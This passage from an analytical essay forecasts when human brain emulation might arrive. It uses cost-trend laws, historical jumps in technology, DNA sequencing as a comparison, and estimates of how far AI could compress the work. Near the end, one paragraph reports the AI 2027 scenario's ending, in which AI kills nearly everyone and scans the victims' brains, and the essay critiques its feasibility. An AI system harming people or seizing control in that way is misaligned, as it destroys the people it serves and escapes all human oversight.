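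Researchers have years of data on mapping and recording, and both have improved a great deal. They have much less data on modelling, and ZAPBench is less than two years old. Present evidence therefore makes a late surge in mapping plausible, but gives much less reason to expect one in modelling. If modelling is the bottleneck, cheaper maps would bring a human emulation closer only if they also helped researchers work out how to use the maps.

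## How often do technologies break from their trends?

When a technology gets cheaper, its cost usually falls at a fairly steady rate for decades, and large jumps are uncommon. Brain mapping has little price data, so the record of other technologies is a useful check on the idea that progress there is about to speed up.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law is best known as the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage each year:

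cost after *t* years = cost today × e^(−rt)

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use the example of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 after falling by about 10% a year since 1980. If the price kept falling at that rate (*r* = 0.10), it would be 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents per watt, in 2030.

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, links cost to experience instead of time. It is also known as the learning curve:

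cost of unit number *x* = cost of the first unit × x^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production then cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. If the cut is 20% (*w* of about 0.32) and the first unit is the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that MICrONS mapped for $100 million, the 500th would cost about $13.5 million and the whole mouse brain about $10 billion. For the rest of the brain to cost only $100 million, as Schons expects, each doubling would have to cut the unit cost by about 70%, so his estimate relies far more on new methods than on practice.

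Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They also tested four alternatives, including one in which cost depends on annual production. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A combination of the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

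The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If production doubles every three years, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall every three years. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better. When one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

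The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law could matter more for brain mapping. If funders stopped paying for maps, Moore's law would still predict falling prices, while Wright's law would predict no change. We can't tell from the historical data which is right, because annual production rarely fell much for any of the 62 technologies.

Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of price and production data, measured in a unit that kept the same function throughout. Brain mapping would not have qualified, because researchers have finished only a handful of connectomes, and those come from different species.

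### How quickly forecasts become unreliable

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong a Moore's law forecast is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts every later price. In the simplest version, for a forecast *τ* years ahead based on *m* years of data:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

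*K* measures how much the yearly changes vary. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the average rate of progress, an error whose effect on the forecast grows every year.

They tested the model on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this correlation brought the predicted errors into line with the real ones.

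A rough version of the method, including the correction, gives a range for the price of mapping a neuron. The price fell from $16,500 in 1986 to about $100 in 2024, so *m* is 38 and the average rate, *r*, is 0.134. Two prices are enough to calculate *r* but not *K*, which can be estimated from *r* because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also vary more. Their fitted line, *K* = 0.02 + 0.76*r*, gives a *K* of about 0.12.

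| Year | Price per neuron on the trend | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | $26 | $8 to $82 |
| 2044 | $6.80 | $1.10 to $41 |
| 2064 | $0.46 | $0.02 to $9 |

By 2064, the top of the forecast range is nearly 400 times the bottom. Each end is about 22 years of average progress from the central forecast, so even a steady trend gives only a rough date.

There is roughly a 70% chance that the price will reach $1 by 2064, which would allow a human connectome for about $100 billion. The chance is about 15% for 10 cents and below 1% for one cent. If the starting price is $1,000, which is more realistic for mammals today, the chance of reaching $1 is only about 15%.

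These percentages are probably too generous. Beyond about 11 years, progress in Farmer and Lafond's data tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though they had few forecasts that far ahead. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because these showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology will improve significantly. The range also doesn't account for the change of species between the two prices.

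Zanichelli and colleagues expect the price to fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. On this model, that price would be nearly nine standard deviations below the trend, so it is practically impossible unless the trend breaks.

### Jumps ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, is a search for such breaks in the history of technology. The researchers gathered likely examples from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They then looked for data on related measures, such as the height of the tallest building, and ended up with 38 trends. To measure a jump, they calculated how early the new result had arrived:

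jump in years = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress at that rate in only five years, a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. In many cases, though, the earlier data were too patchy to show where the trend had been heading. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century from a clear trend:

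| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 years |
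| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 years |

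On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump, or roughly 4% over 40 years. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper limit because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. But the average also includes centuries of slow early history, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looked for what the jumps had in common and found that several involved a threshold. Early aircraft improved steadily for 16 years but could not cross the Atlantic, so they did not affect the record for crossing it. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, they were already around four times as fast as ships. Nuclear weapons also needed a minimum amount of material to work, along with a newly discovered source of energy and a huge budget.

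Other jumps came from unusual goals. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high but could reliably hit only a target the size of a city. Measures of a single feature, such as size, jumped much more often than measures of overall performance.

That pattern is evidence against a sudden fall in the cost of brain mapping. Grace's team found no clear jump in the price of books after the printing press, in the cost of ginning cotton after Eli Whitney's machine, or in the cost-effectiveness of explosives after the atomic bomb. The data were poor in all three cases, so the team could have missed small jumps. At the historical pace, the cost of brain mapping would take 34 years to fall from $100 to $1 per neuron. If it fell that far between 2024 and 2030, that would be a jump of about 28 years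 by the same measure.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress are easier to find. They occurred at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. A single cheap connectome might therefore be a sign of further rapid progress, though Grace describes the link between jumps and rate changes as a quick observation that needs checking.

The first working emulation could resemble the first transatlantic flight, in that brain models might improve for years before one reproduced an animal's behaviour well enough to count as an emulation. Anyone following the range of aircraft could have predicted roughly when they would cross the ocean, but brain modellers have no agreed equivalent of range to follow.

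### S-curves

Exponential trends can't continue forever. Many technologies instead follow an S-curve, in which progress is nearly exponential at first, fastest in the middle and slow near a ceiling. The standard formula, with a ceiling *L*, a growth rate *k* and a midpoint *t₀*, is:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is tiny by comparison, and the formula is almost identical to:

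y(t) ≈ L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

Early data are enough to estimate the growth rate *k* and the product *L* × e^(−*kt*₀), but not the ceiling *L* itself, because a low ceiling with an early midpoint *t*₀ can give the same product as a high ceiling with a late one.

Suppose the volume of brain that researchers can map starts at one cubic millimetre and initially doubles every two years. In one case the volume has a ceiling of 1,000 cubic millimetres, about two mouse brains, and in the other a ceiling of a million, most of a human brain.

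| Years from now | Volume with the low ceiling (mm³) | Volume with the high ceiling (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 32 |
| 20 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 999 | 511,856 |

After ten years the two differ by 3%, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between projects. A forecaster could tell them apart only once the slower one began to level off, about halfway to its ceiling.

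Physics can suggest a technology's limits, but experts sometimes mistake the limit of one method for the limit of the field. Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance. After 1957, physicists thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but the theory described only the materials then in use. In 1986 researchers discovered an unexpected family of ceramic superconductors, and by 1988 the record temperature had reached about 125 kelvin.

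Brain research has possible ceilings of both kinds. Electron microscopy may become impractical at the scale of a human brain, but expansion microscopy could replace it. It is harder to see what would replace light and electrodes for recording neurons deep inside a living brain.

### The effort behind a steady trend

A straight line on a cost chart can also hide a growing workforce. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separate the rate of progress into two parts:

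rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Productivity per researcher fell by about 6.8% a year, and Moore's law continued only because companies kept hiring more researchers. Research productivity fell by roughly 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for efforts to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. Across the whole US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

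Chip density grew by about 35% a year over the same period, so each 1% of progress made the next 1% about 0.2% harder. If brain mapping followed this pattern and the number of researchers never grew, the price per neuron would fall about 40-fold in 40 years, from $100 to $2.50. At the historical rate it would fall about 215-fold, to 46 cents. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured research productivity in brain mapping.

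Bloom and colleagues' findings are a reason to be cautious about any forecast that extends a trend without accounting for who will do the work. But they are less discouraging for a small field like emulation. Fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a tenfold increase would need only a few thousand more. The chip industry has much less room to multiply its workforce again.

### When forecasts are too slow

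DNA sequencing is the best-known case of a cost that fell faster than expected. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, reading a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a 190,000-fold drop. If the cost had halved every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have been around $73,000 in 2022.

The sharpest change came in January 2008, when NHGRI-funded laboratories switched from the chemistry of the Human Genome Project to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. The price fell from about $3 million to about $750,000 within the year. Those two halvings equal four years of progress at the pace of Moore's law, so the 2008 fall would be too small to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. More importantly, prices kept falling quickly afterwards.

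The fall was also partly foreseeable. In 2004 NHGRI began funding new sequencing methods, aiming to cut the cost from about $10 million to $100,000 in five years. A forecaster who knew which methods were in development had some warning that past prices alone would not have given.

The published prices also overstate how much the total cost of sequencing a genome fell. They exclude assembling the sequence, checking its quality and developing the technology. Since 2008, the prices have also been based on the assumption that laboratories can line up the fragments against an existing human genome, which is easier than assembling a new one. Brain mappers can't rely on an existing map in this way because the wiring differs so much between individuals. They also can't leave out proofreading, which has been their largest expense.

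Forecasters have also underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

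Like the survey of neuroscientists, that survey asked researchers to predict when their field would reach a goal decades away. It is a good reason not to treat the median of 2125 for a human emulation as a safe upper limit. But AI developers could test new ideas quickly and had enormous budgets, while emulation researchers must prepare tissue and record from living animals, often with uncertain funding.

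Forecasts over shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Todd predicted 32% on the same test for the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September of that year.

Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone forecasting the cost of brain mapping faces a similar choice between the past rate, with the price halving every five years, and the 11-month halving time that developers expect. But the acceleration in brain mapping is still mostly limited to plans and pilot studies, whereas the one in AI was already visible in results.

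### Which record fits?

DNA sequencing is the best comparison for brain mapping. Both are repetitive, with a price per unit and a known end point. Both also have several competing methods, so a new one can take over when an old one reaches its limit. Doubts about whether proofreading can be automated matter more than doubts about whether mapping is possible.

Sequencing is also an extreme case, because its price fell faster than that of any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, by about 57% a year over 13 years. At that rate, a price falls a hundredfold in five and a half years. The forecast of $1 per neuron by 2030 therefore assumes that brain mapping will nearly match the fastest of 66 technologies. A safer forecast would start from the slower historical trend, with its wide range, and move towards the sequencing rate if laboratories finish mapping whole brains of the same species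 at much lower prices.

Neural modelling has no comparable record, because it has neither a unit price nor a known end point. More importantly, the price histories in these datasets begin only once a product exists, and nobody has yet built an accurate emulation. They are therefore little help in estimating how long a first success takes, and they leave out projects that never produced anything to sell.

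Predictions of scientific breakthroughs are a closer match to predictions of brain emulation, but their record is not encouraging. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* links the poor performance of *MIT Technology Review*'s forecasts to their probable emphasis on technologies that emerge from new science. It suggests that following rapid improvements in components, such as computer chips, might work better. For brain modelling, the obvious components are computing, mapping and recording, but following them may not reveal when someone will work out how to turn the data into a working brain.

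## How much could AI shorten the wait?

AI already does most of the tracing of neurons through brain images, and it is taking over much of the proofreading. It has had far less effect on work with tissue and living animals, where chemistry and cell growth limit the speed. Forecasters disagree about how much AI could shorten the wait for emulation, mainly because they disagree about how much of the remaining work involves tissue and animals and how capable AI will be.

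### What AI can speed up

AI could save the most time in proofreading. The people who corrected the mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, djbinder estimates in the LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* That is a year's work for 150 million people. Even the 80-fold saving that Schons credits to PATHFINDER would leave nearly two million person-years of work, so completing a human connectome will require software that needs almost no human correction.

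Other steps will probably benefit later. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), Dalrymple, who posts as "davidad", discussed emulation with Sandberg and the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart. The discussion includes a ranking of the steps by how soon AI could speed them up:

1. Tracing neurons, where deep learning had been a substantial help since 2017.
2. Modelling a nervous system's activity from its connectome.
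3. Getting more from each image, by letting software choose where to point the microscope's beam.
4. Engineering the microscopes and the machines that slice and prepare samples.
5. Planning the manufacture of the microscopes and keeping a huge fleet of them in repair.

Three years later, modelling's second-place ranking looks too high. AI can fit a model to recordings very well, but for most brains the recordings don't exist. Another risk, raised in the discussion, is that researchers could adjust a flexible model's settings for years without noticing that they had left out some process entirely. AI assistants could check the simulator, the scan and the recordings for errors in parallel, but working out what is missing takes a much deeper understanding of the brain.

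Some of that checking needs no tissue. Sandberg proposed a test called the neural pretty-printer, which starts with an artificial network whose function is known. A program converts the network into realistic neurons, folds them into a three-dimensional shape and produces a fake scan. The reconstruction software then tries to recover the original function. AI could run thousands of these tests, though they can only reveal problems that someone thought to build into the fake brain.

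AI can also reduce the number of experiments researchers need by helping them choose the most informative ones, but each experiment still takes as long as before.

### What stays slow

To prepare a brain for expansion microscopy, technicians fix it, cut it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each, set each block in a gel, swell it twice and stain it. djbinder estimates that each block takes four or five days, nearly all of it spent waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in. A laboratory can process thousands of blocks at once, but preparing the whole brain still takes at least several weeks.

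To learn how synapses change with experience, researchers could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then chemically preserve and examine them at different times. This would be slow because the neurons need one to three months to mature. Examining them also destroys them, so each neuron gives only one measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed.

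Computer simulation might replace some of these experiments. A program can track all the molecules inside a synapse at every moment. At present this costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a real experiment. In one benchmark, one node of a supercomputer took about ten days to simulate ten seconds in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse. AI could greatly improve the simulation algorithms, and this is the main way it might avoid the wait for neurons to mature.

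Testing an emulation against animals also takes time. To find out whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze after a month as well as a real mouse does, researchers have to wait a month to test the real one. As AI speeds up tracing and modelling, such testing will probably take up a growing share of the schedule.

### After superintelligence

djbinder gives the most detailed estimate of the fastest possible schedule, asking how long emulation would take if superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at almost everything) arrived tomorrow. Proofreading would then cost almost nothing, but three steps would remain.

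| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | At least two batches of neurons, each taking 1–3 months to mature |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Preparing and scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation and the number of microscopes |

The steps total 7 to 20 months. The essay gives about six months as a very optimistic estimate, which requires some steps to overlap, and more than a year as a more realistic one. Its summary is more cautious and suggests that emulation could come several years after AGI, but probably not several months after.

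The scanning estimate starts from LICONN, the expansion method with the finest detail. One ordinary microscope using it covers about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. The faster ExA-SPIM system captures 56 times as many voxels per second. If it could match that speed on tissue prepared for LICONN, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, or 16,000 microscopes running for one year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $3–4 billion. The appendix's lower figure of $1–2 billion covers only components.

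The essay's two best-known numbers, 16,000 microscopes and six months, refer to different projects. With 16,000 microscopes, the human scan alone takes a year and the whole project takes 17 to 28 months. Finishing the scan in three months takes about 64,000 microscopes, at a cost of $11–16 billion. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so even 16,000 would take several decades to make at that rate. The essay assumes that a superintelligence could organise the factories while the neurons were still growing.

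Several other assumptions matter as much:

- **The microscope.** Nobody has yet combined LICONN's detail with ExA-SPIM's speed.
- **The labels.** Each pass under the microscope can show four to six kinds of molecule, and repeated staining has reached about 20. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds. At five per pass, 200 labels would take 40 passes and 640,000 microscope-years.
- **The neurons.** The plan learns the rules of plasticity from cells in dishes, but the essay itself warns that these may not behave as they do in a brain.
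- **The test.** Two to four months with a mouse can't show whether an emulation stays sane for years.

This is also one person's estimate. The author says the ideas are their own, but they wrote the essay with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which produced most of the appendices and therefore much of the arithmetic. The figures for maturing neurons and preparing tissue are probably the most reliable, because laboratories do both every day.

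A better scanning method would change the estimate of how much AI could shorten the wait. According to the essay, even a superintelligence probably couldn't find one, because a scan has to extract petabytes of detail from deep inside an object, and no known signal can carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. This argument is reasonable for living brains but weaker for preserved ones, where X-rays might replace slicing and there is no obvious physical limit near today's scanning speeds.

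### 16,000 microscopes or 600,000

Dalrymple had proposed a similar project three years earlier, at the 2023 workshop in Oxford, in a talk on uploading for people who expected transformative AI within ten years. According to Foresight Institute's summary, he rejected electron microscopy and tiny implanted sensors in favour of expansion microscopy with fluorescent labels for the receptors at each synapse. Researchers would first practise on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. They would record an organoid's activity, slice and scan the organoid, and train an AI system to predict the activity from the scan. Once the predictions were good enough, they would scan a whole human brain and use the AI to fill in whatever the scan could not show.

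Dalrymple called this the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* he worked out the cost of the microscopes:

- A human brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres, swollen 11-fold in each direction, fills about 1.9 cubic metres.
- A light-sheet microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres per second, so the scan takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time.
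- Finishing in ten years takes about 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

That comes to six million microscope-years, nearly 400 times djbinder's figure, even though both plans use expanded tissue and light microscopes. The gap comes from microscope speed. LICONN's published rate, measured in expanded tissue per second, is already about 17 times what Dalrymple assumed. The other factor of 56 comes from the microscope that nobody has built. If that microscope never works, a human scan would take 900,000 microscope-years, much closer to Dalrymple's total.

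Mass production would make the microscopes cheaper. The discussion suggests that if the price fell by 20% with each doubling of output, the last of 600,000 would cost 1.4% as much as the first. But that figure assumes production starts with a single microscope and doubles 19 times. If manufacturers had already built 1,000, only about nine doublings would remain, and the last microscope would cost about 13% of today's price.

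X-rays offer a cheaper route. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, and Dalrymple estimated that 300 synchrotron beamlines could scan the brain in ten years for about $3 billion. At the workshop, Logan Collins, a researcher at Washington University, thought a single optimised beamline might do it in about a year, though at lower resolution. According to djbinder's essay, the sharpest X-ray method has so far imaged only pieces tens of micrometres across, at a rate that would take millions of years for a human brain. X-rays also show very few kinds of label, so this route works only if we can infer a synapse's receptors from its shape, and testing that would require the fluorescent labels anyway.

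Dalrymple thought the plan was most likely to fail because of the labels, and gave about a 70% chance that receptors and similar proteins would be a serious obstacle. The plan also aims at less than a full emulation. He said the upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery, because nobody has solved plasticity. His earlier forecast for the worm is another reason to be cautious about the date, though this time he made unlimited funding an explicit condition.

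### Do the gains multiply?

Schons considered AI when he made his forecast but mostly left it out. In Asimov Press, he writes that he expects AI to speed up some parts of the work extraordinarily, but doubts that these gains will multiply across a pipeline with dozens of interdependent steps. He also cites other obstacles, including the price of specialised equipment, the ethics of working with human brain tissue, and skills that people learn only through years of lab work.

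A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why the slow steps matter so much. If a project would take *T* years without AI, and AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then:

time with AI = T × [(1 − p) + p/s]

Schons's date in the late 2040s is about 22 years away. The shares below are invented, because nobody has measured them.

| Share of the schedule AI can speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
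|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.1 years | 11.1 years |
| 75% | 7.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 90% | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |

If AI can speed up only half the work in a 20-year schedule, making that half 100 times faster instead of ten saves only about one more year. At the 100-fold speed, raising the share from 50% to 90% saves about eight years. To finish everything within a year, the work that AI can't speed up would have to take up less than 5% of the schedule.

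The essay by djbinder arrives at about a year by also shortening the physical work, with tens of thousands of microscopes running at once. Schons was writing about AI in a small field with little money, so the two estimates are more compatible than their dates make them look. Schons and djbinder disagree mainly about how many attempts the project will need. More microscopes make each attempt faster, but researchers can't start the second attempt until they know what went wrong with the first.

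In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including neuroscience, into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could compress a century into one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them to learn what they can't deduce. He believes uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but thinks technical and social obstacles will likely delay it beyond those five to ten years, even with powerful AI.

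Amodei's numbers imply that, without AI, uploading would take longer than 50 to 100 years, which is close to the surveyed neuroscientists' median but far from Schons's date. A tenfold speed-up would cut the neuroscientists' wait from about a century to ten years, and Schons's from 22 years to about two. Together, Schons's schedule and Amodei's speed-up therefore imply an emulation roughly two years after powerful AI, though neither of them draws that conclusion.

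Amodei does allow for unexpected advances in recording neural activity, one of the hardest obstacles to emulating a mammal. He mentions molecular ticker tapes, a proposed technique in which each neuron would store a chemical record of its own firing for researchers to read later. If AI made this technique work, modellers would no longer have to infer nearly all of a large brain's activity from its structure.

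The earliest date comes from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems become superhuman researchers in autumn 2027. *Brain uploading by October 2028?* (Clark, 2025) reports that the scenario lists brain uploading as an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one that October. October is less than a year after the scenario's first superintelligence, which is close to the fastest schedule djbinder thinks possible. But the scenario's new robot factories don't reach a million robots a month until the end of 2028, which leaves them little time to build the microscopes.

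In one of AI 2027's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, and robots scan the victims' brains for "future study or revival". Scanning even one person in a million worldwide, or about 8,000 brains, would take about 128 million microscope-years at djbinder's rate, so the story requires either a far better method or an enormous industry. AI 2027 describes this part of the scenario as guesswork about systems more capable than any human. The date also depends on AI progressing as fast as the story assumes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, now puts his median for fully automated programming at mid-2028, later than in the story, according to AI Futures Project.

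### With AGI and without it

Almost nobody expects emulation to come before AGI. Forecasters on Metaculus give emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence, and a separate question there on whether uploading will precede AGI also stood at 1%. These forecasts are only about which comes first, so someone who expected emulation one year after AGI could give the same 1% answer as someone who expected it a century after AGI.

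Forecasters increasingly give one date if AGI arrives soon and another if it doesn't, because the obstacles differ. Without AGI, the date depends on a few hundred researchers, their funding and the falling cost of brain maps. AGI could supply millions of tireless researchers, and the date would then depend on how fast they can run experiments on tissue and animals.

The wait also depends on whether anybody still wants an emulation. By djbinder's estimate, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a human, and AI would be far cheaper than either. Demand would have to come from people who wanted to survive as software or scientists who wanted to study a brain. Governments might ban work on emulation, and an AI catastrophe could end it. AGI could therefore make emulation possible much sooner and still leave a substantial chance that it never happens.

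The chance of emulation by a given year combines both worlds:

P(emulation by *t*) = P(AGI soon) × P(by *t*, given AGI soon) + P(no AGI soon) × P(by *t*, given no AGI soon)

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the mid-2030s. If it does, she expects a human emulation around 2045, with a standard deviation of five years. If it doesn't, she expects one around 2100, with a standard deviation of 20 years. To keep the arithmetic simple, she assumes emulation eventually arrives in both cases.

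| Period | Chance that the first emulation arrives |
|---|---|
| 2030s | 8% |
| 2040s | 34% |
| 2050s | 9% |
| 2060s | 2% |
| 2070s | 5% |
| 2080s | 7% |
| 2090s | 10% |
| 2100s | 10% |
| 2110s | 7% |
| 2120s and later | 8% |

Her forecast has one peak in the 2040s and a lower, wider one around 2100. The median is 2056, but she gives that year only about a 0.4% chance, roughly a tenth of the chance she gives 2045. She thinks an emulation will probably arrive either before the 2050s or well after them, so the median alone is misleading.

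The median is also very sensitive to her opinion about AI. If her views on neuroscience stay the same but she raises the chance of early AGI to 60%, the median moves to 2050. If she lowers the chance to 40%, the median moves to 2081.

The Metaculus forecast for a full human emulation is very wide and could well be a mixture of this kind. But its median of 2073 is hard to reconcile with a belief that emulation quickly follows AGI, unless the forecasters also expect AGI to take decades. They may think that emulation will remain difficult for a superintelligence, or that nobody will bother to build an emulation. Or they may have answered the questions about emulation and AGI without comparing them.

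The value of today's research also depends on whether AGI arrives soon. Schons thinks that $100 million spent now could produce the first fly or fish emulation, on which the rest of his schedule depends. But djbinder estimates that if AGI arrives within 20 years, all the field's work before then would bring a human emulation forward by only half a month to three months, because AI would redo most of that work faster and better. That estimate is little more than a guess. Recordings from living animals might hold their value better than it assumes, since even a superintelligence would have to record the animals in real time.
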